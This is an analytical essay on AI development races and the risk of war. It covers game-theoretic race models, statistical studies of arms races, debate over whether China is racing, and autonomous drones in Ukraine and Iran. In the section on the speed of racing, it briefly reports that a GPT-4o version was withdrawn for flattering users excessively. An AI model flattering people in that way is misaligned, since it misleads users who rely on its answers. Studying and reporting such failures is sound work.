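### Richardson's model of an arms race

The classic model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Let x and y be the levels of arms in two states. In the symmetric version, each level changes over time as follows:

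dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

The term ay represents the first state adding arms in proportion to its rival's arsenal, and a measures how strongly it reacts. The term mx is the restraining effect of cost, which grows with the state's own arsenal. The constant g represents standing grievance, which makes a state arm even against an unarmed rival. If the state feels goodwill instead, g is negative.

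Arms stop growing when the pressures balance. If the two states are alike, each settles at an arms level of g/(m − a). With m and g both at 1, that level is 2 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.9. Once a reaches 1, each state's reaction to the other is at least as strong as the restraint of cost, and arms grow without limit. A modest increase in suspicion can therefore have a very large effect if the two states already react strongly to each other.

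Reactivity similarly multiplies the effect of grievance. Doubling g from 1 to 2 adds 2 to each side's arms when a is 0.5, but 10 when a is 0.9. The multiplier also applies to reductions in grievance. If only one of the two highly reactive states (a = 0.9, g = 1) gave up its grievance, its own arms would fall from 10 to about 4.7, and its rival's would fall to about 5.3 even though the rival's attitude had not changed.

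If two states react strongly to each other's arms, an observer watching for a few years would struggle to tell whether their race would level off. In the symmetric case, the distance from the final level halves in about 1.4 periods when a is 0.5, but takes about seven periods to halve when a is 0.9.

AI may also weaken the restraint that cost puts on arms, because a commercial AI system can pay for itself and still have military uses, while a missile earns nothing. If this lowered m from 1 to 0.8, arms would settle at 3.3 instead of 2 in the less reactive case and grow without limit in the more reactive one. No one has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

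Richardson found that his equations closely fitted the military budgets of the main European alliances from 1909 to 1913. Later researchers had more trouble finding clear evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union set their budgets in reaction to each other, since those budgets also depended on domestic politics and habit. Richardson said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations do not include a decision to fight, so Fearon's objection that arming alone does not explain a war applies to them too.

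### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that, unlike Richardson's arms race, has a finishing line. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

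The winning team gets 1 if its AI is safe, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When a rival wins safely, each other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that e measures how a team compares a disaster with a rival's victory. At 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

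Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster, the other team can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − d. Overtaking is worth s − d to that team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the risk falls to 50 per cent, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe.

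The size of the lead depends on luck. If both teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent at full enmity (e = 1), 42 per cent when e is 0.5 and about 10 per cent when e is 0.1. Adding teams tends to raise the risk because the gap between the two most capable teams shrinks.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams in this example knew neither side's capability, both would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50 per cent instead of 67. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety margin to stay in front. Being behind may also encourage risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human participants, links unsafe choices to falling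 behind rather than to defending a lead, though a laboratory game has much lower stakes than a government's decision.

The model assumes that once one team builds powerful AI, the others can never catch up, and that a disaster harms everyone equally. It does not include war itself, although hostility between states would raise e.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the conditions under which two governments would choose to race. Each government decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop general AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and spend less on reducing risk. The country that gets general AI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one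 accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is greater than the gain, accelerating alone would leave a country worse off, so both can keep to the baseline.

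Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country gains by accelerating whether its rival holds back (from 6 to 7) or accelerates (from 3 to 5). When c is 3, it loses by accelerating first but still gains by following, from 1 to 3. Following brings a gain however large c becomes, because once the rival has accelerated, the country bears the same cost whatever it does. Greater danger can therefore make restraint possible, but only if each government believes that the other will hold back.

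Abraham and colleagues then let the two countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that general AI arrives and ends the game. A country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating in every later round. This threat works best when general AI seems far away, because the rival then has many rounds of ordinary benefits to lose. In the example with c at 1, suppose a round without general AI brings each country 1 if neither accelerates and 0.5 if both do, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. Restraint then lasts only if the chance of general AI arriving in a given round is below 50 per cent. An agreement that holds for years could therefore fail just as the technology comes within reach. The punishment also works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated.

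The dilemma depends on the value of being first (A) being much larger than the value of being second (B). If being second were nearly as good, governments would have little reason to accelerate, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second might even be better. They also assume that governments direct their companies' choices and that both governments agree on the risks and rewards. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for the United States and China.

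*Against racing to AGI* also starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs that advocates of racing would assign, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its risks. Each country still does better by racing, whether its rival races (1 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). Their case against racing therefore also depends on their other two claims, that winning may bring less than advocates expect and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

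### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a later point, when two states are already racing and either could deploy general AI. He concludes that a greater danger would not make them hold back. Let V be the value of general AI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the harm to each state if it is not. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

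Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys AI even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

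Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. A state will want to lead once V passes 12.5, but it can't expect to gain until V passes 37.5. At a V of 20, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20, so the state deploys although it expects a loss. If D is 1,000 instead, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

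The problem is worse when a state believes it is more cautious than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own chance of building safe AI is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.7. With D at 100, it expects a safety benefit of 10 from going first. In this example that covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy an AI with almost no economic value just to prevent its rival from deploying one.

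These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that each state expects its rival to deploy at once and just as unsafely, so it chooses only between leading and following. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −14 or −20. Tan's result therefore shows how hard it is to stop once each side is sure the other is about to deploy, but not that they were bound to get into that position. The second assumption is that the state that follows gets almost nothing. If it received 40 per cent of the benefits instead, both thresholds in the example with D at 100 would be 62.5, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan accordingly recommends sharing the benefits, as well as making developers liable for harm.

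Other models lead to different conclusions about danger and openness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. In Tan's model, the risk makes no difference to the decision to go first. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found visible capabilities dangerous. Knowledge of a rival's progress could help enforce an agreement, but it could also frighten a leader that has no agreement.

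Most of these models concern accidents. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to war by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is sabotage. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition less stable. Root's treatment of repeated play gives reason to doubt that states will learn restraint simply by dealing with each other repeatedly. Counting the accumulated risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

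### Does the winner take everything?

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the winner takes all, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the lead rather than on reaching a particular level first. A country with an AI at level 30 might overwhelm one whose best system is at level 15, but have little power over one at level 29. Each advance may also require more computing power and data than the last, which would make it easier to catch up than to pull ahead.

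A country that is behind can also copy its rival's AI. If it stole the files of a finished model, it could close much of the gap overnight, provided it had the chips and expertise to use them. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. The country might also train its own system on the answers its rival's system gives.

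The assumption that the winner takes everything could still turn out to be true. If AI began to improve AI research very quickly, a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question, and governments will have to act before they know the answer. Believing the assumption would be enough to start a race, even if it were false. In the models, this mistake is harmful because both countries accept a danger for a prize that does not exist.

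### How arming could lead to war

An arms race can affect the chance of war by changing the width of the bargaining range. Robert Powell and others have studied cases where the arms needed to keep the peace are expensive. Suppose two equal states would each lose 0.1 by fighting, so the range is 0.2 wide. If war would settle the dispute and end the need to arm, while peace requires each state to spend 0.05 on arms, the range shrinks to 0.1. If peace requires each to spend 0.1, the range disappears. A state may then fight because it cannot afford to keep arming.

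A race can also leave one state falling behind, which gives it a motive for preventive attack. But arms can make war less likely by making it more destructive, as nuclear weapons are supposed to do. Theory alone does not establish which effect is larger.

Some arms races have been followed by war and others have not. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914 and then fought, though Britain had largely won the naval race by 1912 and the crisis that led to war began in the Balkans. Britain and France had several naval races in the nineteenth century without going to war over them. The United States, Britain and Japan ended a battleship race by treaty in 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded their nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting each other directly.

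### The statistics on arms races and war

In 1979 Michael Wallace published what seemed to be very strong evidence that arms races are dangerous. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 per cent) ended in war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only three (4 per cent) ended in war. Researchers who study war almost never find a difference this large.

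Paul Diehl re-examined the evidence in 1983 and found that much of the difference came from how Wallace had counted. Wallace had treated the pairs of opponents in the two world wars as separate cases, so a few very large wars accounted for most of his total. His index of arms races also multiplied the two states' rates of growth, so a rapid build-up by one state could produce a high score even if the other was hardly arming. Diehl combined the linked cases and required both sides to be building up. In his revised data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

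Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement in 1997. She compared different measures and sets of cases and found that mutual build-ups made a dispute between major powers more likely to escalate, though the effect was far smaller than in Wallace's figures. The link was much clearer before the Second World War than after. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason for the change, and a very important one for the United States and China, but many other things also changed after 1945.

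All these studies began with disputes, so they could not show whether arms races cause disputes. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead began with pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals, and looked for periods in which both increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Rivals in an arms race were more likely both to have a militarised dispute and to go to war than rivals that were not.

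That is better evidence, since it compares hostile states with other hostile states. It still can't establish that the arms caused the wars, because states that dislike each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of states, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly. Eighty of the hostile pairs are in an arms race, and a fifth of all hostile pairs go to war whether they arm or not. Forty-five of the friendly pairs are building up arms, and 1 per cent of all friendly pairs go to war, again whether they arm or not. About 13 per cent of the arming pairs would go to war, against 1.4 per cent of the others, even though arms had no effect.

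Comparing only rivals removes part of this problem, but some rivalries are more intense than others. A government that expects a war next year will arm this year, so the danger of war may cause the build-up. Even if arms deter attack, they could look harmful in the statistics, because states would arm most when war was already likely. There have been too few wars between great powers for statistical controls to separate these possibilities reliably.

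The studies measure military budgets and soldiers, so the money that American technology companies spend on data centres would not count as an arms race. The results therefore apply better to a military race in AI weapons than to a commercial race or a state race for general AI. At most, the statistics suggest that a mutual military build-up between rivals is a warning sign of war and may add to the risk of it.

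### Would a faster race be safer?

Slowing down might not reduce the danger of an AI race. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues for shortening the ambiguous period before general AI. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, a quick and fairly open advance would give both sides a clearer idea of what they faced.

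Kreps also expects general AI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, trace the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and see how a rival might interpret their actions. If both sides used similar assumptions, they would be less likely to misread each other. She would let states keep secrets, because published test results, estimates of computing power and records of energy use could reveal enough. States could take part voluntarily.

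Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because competition tempts developers to spend less time on safety. He gives evidence that this is already happening. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, while more recent reports describe outside testing that lasted days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. As armed forces adopt the technology, the same haste could cause accidents with much worse results, or give leaders only weeks to respond to an apparent shift in power.

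Part of this disagreement is about dates. Kreps places full general AI 15 to 30 years away, so the period of ambiguity she wants to shorten would be long. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will be better and cheaper than people at almost every valuable task people do on a computer. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and governments will have very little time to prepare.

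Kreps's nuclear example also fits her argument poorly. The crises she lists happened after the atomic bomb had arrived, and all but the first happened after both sides had it. Experience, better communication and forces that could survive an attack made relations between the two sides steadier, but these took time to develop. General AI could likewise arrive without making anyone's intentions clearer.

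Kreps's strongest point concerns openness, which a race tends to destroy. She concedes that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competitors keep research secret to stop others from copying it. They also calculate that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

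If both countries shared in faster progress, the balance of power between them might not shift, so the speed would not necessarily cause the sudden change in power that makes preventive war attractive. But neither government could count on progress being shared. Openness seems useful whether progress is fast or slow. The argument for also moving faster depends on rivals staying open while they race, and there is little reason to expect that from either history or the models of racing.

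### Is China racing for general AI?

A race needs at least two participants, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the idea of an AI race has taken hold in the United States without good evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or public statements and behaviour in China that clearly indicate a sprint. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

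Some of those actors stand to gain from the story. Technology companies can use it to argue against regulation, and Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. The story may still be true, and some of the people who repeat it probably believe it, but these interests are a reason to check it against what China has done.

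China's official policy emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. The 2025 "AI Plus" plan set targets for its adoption by industry, government and the public. Abraham and colleagues also note evidence that China may care more about spreading AI widely, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. A government that expected the first general AI to give its builder a decisive advantage would have less reason to use scarce computing power for ordinary applications.

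There is also a serious case that China's leaders want to race for general AI. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI, though also to its risks. DeepSeek's founder has said his company aims to build general AI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced that his company would work toward superintelligence. The state has invested heavily in making advanced chips at home. Its leaders may want to race but be held back by a shortage of such chips, and a secret programme would leave little public trace.

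Most of this evidence fits a less alarming explanation equally well. A government might want its own chips because American export controls have cut it off from foreign ones, and a company might announce a grand ambition to attract investors. Under the definition in *Against racing to AGI*, racing also requires the goal of being first to dominate other decisions, and an ambition to lead in AI is weaker than that. Public evidence shows that Chinese companies are competing to build very capable AI and that the Chinese state wants to lead in the technology, but it does not show that the state is racing to build general AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they did not think an AGI race had begun.

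American policy is also inconsistent. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire general AI. Yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to sell such chips to its rival if it were convinced that the first country to reach general AI would rule the world.

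Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race will nevertheless create one, because Chinese leaders may feel they have to compete if they believe the United States is trying to gain control over them. In Richardson's terms, China would be reacting to what it thinks America has, which can be much more than it really has. Rendall and colleagues think such a race could most easily lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own territory. If both governments came to see those chips as the key to general AI, each would have more to lose in a dispute that was already dangerous.

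## How autonomous weapons change the cost of using force

A race in AI weapons could raise the risk of war by reducing what states lose by fighting. Fearon's model counts all such losses, including money and soldiers' lives, as the cost of war. Leaders may also lose political support when soldiers die. Autonomous weapons could reduce all three losses, because they need fewer people near the front and keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. How far they have reduced these losses depends on how many of the weapons armed forces have and how much the weapons can do without people.

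### Which weapons choose their own targets

A weapon meets the definition of autonomous only if it selects what it attacks. People choose the targets for most drones in use in 2026, although news reports call many drones autonomous because they fly themselves.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| First-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video | The pilot | No |
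| Drone with target lock | The pilot, before the drone finishes the attack alone | No |
| Long-range drone that flies to set coordinates | The person who programs it | No |
| Russian Molniya drones on trial in Zaporizhzhia | A person picks the site, and software picks the object to hit | In a narrow sense |
| Russian V2U drone | Software, after launch | Yes, if Ukraine's analysis is right |
| Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars | The weapon, within a set area | Yes |
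| Guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship | The weapon, once the crew switches it to automatic | Yes |

Autonomous weapons are older than today's AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) points out that some torpedoes in the Second World War steered toward sound, and that dozens of countries have used automatic guns to defend their ships for years. Such weapons attack a narrow class of objects that give off a distinctive signal, while a small drone with cameras and image recognition can look for vehicles or people. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) in 16 countries. Specifications suggest that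 more than a dozen of these models could hunt individual people. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used them without supervision.

In Ukraine, most AI guidance takes over only at the end of an attack. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes target lock, in which a person marks a target for the drone's camera and the drone then follows it, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, this kind of guidance raises the hit rate of first-person-view (FPV) drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine, and a guidance module costs $50 to $100, as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using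 only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports. If a drone costs $500 (an assumed price), the cost of hitting one target falls from at least $4,000 to between $550 and $1,200, even though a person still chooses the target.

The CSIS study's finding that there were no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield now looks too strong, at least for Russian weapons. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe writes that Russia reportedly fielded the V2U drone in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer on board that could recognise objects and select targets. Examples recovered late in 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. The targeting software is better evidence of autonomy than the missing equipment, which proves little by itself because a drone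 flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts concluded the drone had acted autonomously. It was one of about six flying together, none of which sent radio signals. The experts said the code on its computer showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. An operator had apparently sent it to the petrol station to find a target such as a propane tank on its own. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that before it could do so, it failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded.

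Whether this drone was an autonomous weapon depends on whether its target was the petrol station, which a person chose, or the tank, which software was meant to choose. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in exposing Russian methods, but reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed which model they were.

Ukraine is testing such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had attacked targets in Crimea with a drone that chose them without a radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced the drone. Ukraine has also used automated gun turrets to shoot down Russian drones, one of them with about 50 rounds, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. The turrets are autonomous weapons if they fire without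 a person approving each shot. Nobody has a reliable count of autonomous weapons in this war. Even drones that use AI only to navigate or finish an attack seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed, as McAuliffe notes in Salon.

### How many drones states have

Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024. Its armed forces bought 10,000 with AI features that year, or one for every 200 produced. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites independent analysts who estimate that production of air and sea drones reached four million in 2025 and could reach five or six million in 2026. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister spoke of a higher figure for 2026, more than seven million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Миллионы дронов за год* (2026). In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this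 year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects eight or nine million FPV drones alone. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October, deliveries to the army were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025.

Figures for Russia are even less certain. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than in 2025, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026). But TechRadar cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year. Both figures come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and they can't both be accurate for current production.

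According to the same outlet, China makes roughly two million drones a year, most of them cheap civilian models. It could probably turn much of that industry to military use. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how well its drones would perform in one. The United States buys cheap drones on a much smaller scale than Russia or Ukraine. One recent Pentagon order was for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company.

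The United States first used its cheap long-range drone, LUCAS, in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026. LUCAS copies Iran's Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). In July, American forces attacked Iran with both air and sea drones, according to Prentis's *The American Shahed* (2026). Iran's Shaheds in turn hit American equipment and installations in the Middle East, according to Digi24's *Cum construiește Rusia mașinăria de război a viitorului*. On 25 October Iran said it had shot down a LUCAS over the port of Bandar Abbas, but the United States had not confirmed this when DeCamp wrote *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026).

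Airforce Technology's *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones* (2026) describes LUCAS as able to operate autonomously. That description would also fit a drone that finds its own way to a place a person has chosen, which is not an autonomous weapon. None of these accounts describes a weapon in the Iran war selecting its own target. The war is evidence that cheap long-range drones are spreading, and that the United States, which has the most expensive armed forces in the world, now copies them from Iran, a much poorer country.

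### The argument that fewer dead soldiers means more wars

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make war more common even if the weapons worked well, complied with basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than ordinary weapons do. They admit that these assumptions are optimistic, but make them to show that the danger does not depend on malfunctions or superhuman AI.

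One argument is that autonomous weapons make governments more willing to start or expand wars. When machines take over the tasks in which soldiers die, a government expects fewer of its own people to be killed, and so less of the public anger that helps restrain it. More capable machines can replace more soldiers, so technical progress makes the problem worse.

Autonomous weapons make an invasion of a much weaker state easier to justify to the public at home. Between equally matched states, they make small clashes more likely, and any of these could grow into a larger war. Weaker states that can't kill an invader's soldiers on the battlefield may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Fewer soldiers and journalists would be there to see what happens, which makes it easier to hide war crimes and weapons that don't work.

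Even if autonomous weapons reduced the deaths in each war, total deaths could rise if countries fought more often. For example, if the weapons halved the deaths in each war but a country fought three wars instead of one, total deaths would rise by half.

This is an argument about incentives rather than a test of them, and its first step is only partly true so far, because drones still need many people. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Russia's drone forces have 101,000 soldiers and are due to grow to 165,500 by the end of 2026. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without losing anyone. The announcement doesn't show that the machines acted by themselves. In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control. Full autonomy could reduce the number of people needed by letting one person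 supervise many weapons.

The argument about weak states assumes they won't have such weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give good reasons to think they will. The computer in one advanced American drone performs 100 trillion operations a second, far below the 2023 American export limit they cite of 4,800 trillion. The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says resellers offer it widely. Iran, though much weaker than the United States, could hit American installations with drones. A strong state might therefore be able to wage war at little loss to itself only until its victim has bought or built drones of its own.

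When two equally matched states fight, autonomous weapons on one side don't protect its people from those on the other. They can spare lives in a skirmish in which two navies shoot down each other's drones, but a full war would still kill soldiers and civilians in large numbers. The argument that these weapons make war between such states more likely therefore depends on whether small clashes escalate, and the evidence on that is mixed.

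### Less room for error

Cheaper war narrows the bargaining range without closing it, which leaves less room for mistakes. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at pA, while B puts its own chance at pB. A will not accept less than pA − cA, and B will not accept less than pB − cB. No division can satisfy both if these minimum shares add up to more than 1, which happens when

pA + pB > 1 + cA + cB

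If both states judged the odds correctly, pA and pB would add up to 1. Anything above that is their combined overconfidence. If each believes it has a 55 per cent chance of winning, their combined overconfidence is 0.1. With costs of 0.1 each, both would settle for 0.45, which leaves 0.1 to spare. If cheaper weapons cut the costs to 0.03 each, both hold out for 0.52. Their demands then add up to 1.04, more than there is to divide, so the same overconfidence can now lead to war.

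If, to use invented numbers, combined overconfidence were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25, then across many crises 20 per cent would have no acceptable settlement at the higher costs, and 76 per cent would have none at the lower costs. War would not necessarily follow each time, because a government that meets unexpected resistance may realise that it has overestimated its chances and reduce its demands.

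If only A's cost falls to 0.03, a peaceful deal remains possible with a combined overconfidence of up to 0.13, so an error of 0.1 still does not rule one out. But with even odds, the minimum share A will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.47. If A currently has 0.45, it previously preferred peace but now prefers war unless B gives it more. A well-informed B would make the concession. Autonomous weapons that lower only one side's costs may therefore lead to successful threats against weaker states, which would not appear in counts of wars.

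A state with lower costs of war is also more willing to gamble that war would be very costly for its rival. In the earlier example of hidden costs, A made the larger demand only if it thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance that war would be very costly for B. If A's own cost falls from 0.1 to 0.03, it makes that demand when it thinks the chance is above about 39 per cent.

A first-strike advantage also becomes more dangerous when war costs less. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and whichever attacks first wins it with probability 0.55. If war costs each side 0.1, each can expect 0.45 from attacking first, so both would accept any split that gives each at least that much. If war costs each side 0.03, each can expect 0.52 from attacking first. No split gives both that much, so they have no deal even though neither has misjudged anything.

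Autonomous weapons may also make leaders more overconfident. No two states with large numbers of them have fought each other, so armies have to guess how their systems would perform against an enemy's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that officials may overrate a weapon when few outsiders can observe it in action. The war in Ukraine reduces this uncertainty because every armed force can study it, but planners can learn less from it about a war at sea between the United States and China.

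### Does the public care less when machines fight?

Casualties seem to reduce public support for a war. The political scientist John Mueller found that, in both the Korean and Vietnam wars, American support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern held in a future war, replacing enough soldiers with machines to cut casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 would leave support about 15 points higher. Later research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler suggests that people tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win, so support may not fall so regularly as casualties rise.

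James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the effect of drones more directly, in survey experiments published by the US Army War College in 2015. They described military operations to Americans and randomly assigned how the force would be applied in the version each person read, so differences between the people could not explain differences in support. Respondents were more willing to support an attack with drones than one with ground troops, as the argument about political cost predicts.

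Those drones had human pilots, but Michael Horowitz asked Americans about autonomous weapons in two 2016 survey experiments. Earlier polls had found wide opposition to such weapons, but he found that opposition depended on the circumstances. People were much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. Political resistance might therefore be weakest when an arms race is under way and soldiers are at risk.

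These experiments measure what people say about imaginary operations. They also mostly reflect two decades of American strikes on militants, who could not strike the United States with anything comparable. In a 2015 Pew survey, 58 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, and 35 per cent disapproved. Someone who approves of such strikes may still oppose an attack on a nuclear power, whatever the weapons.

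The 2011 intervention in Libya shows how leaders can use a low risk of casualties to argue that they don't need legislative approval to keep fighting. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. The campaign went on for months without congressional approval, even after the House of Representatives voted against authorising it. Crewed aircraft carried out much of the campaign, so the case is about low-risk force in general, but autonomous weapons would let leaders make the same argument more often.

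Autonomous weapons may loosen political restraint less in countries where leaders have little fear of voters, because those leaders are less restrained to begin with. Russia, for example, has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. The weapons would still save such a government soldiers and money.

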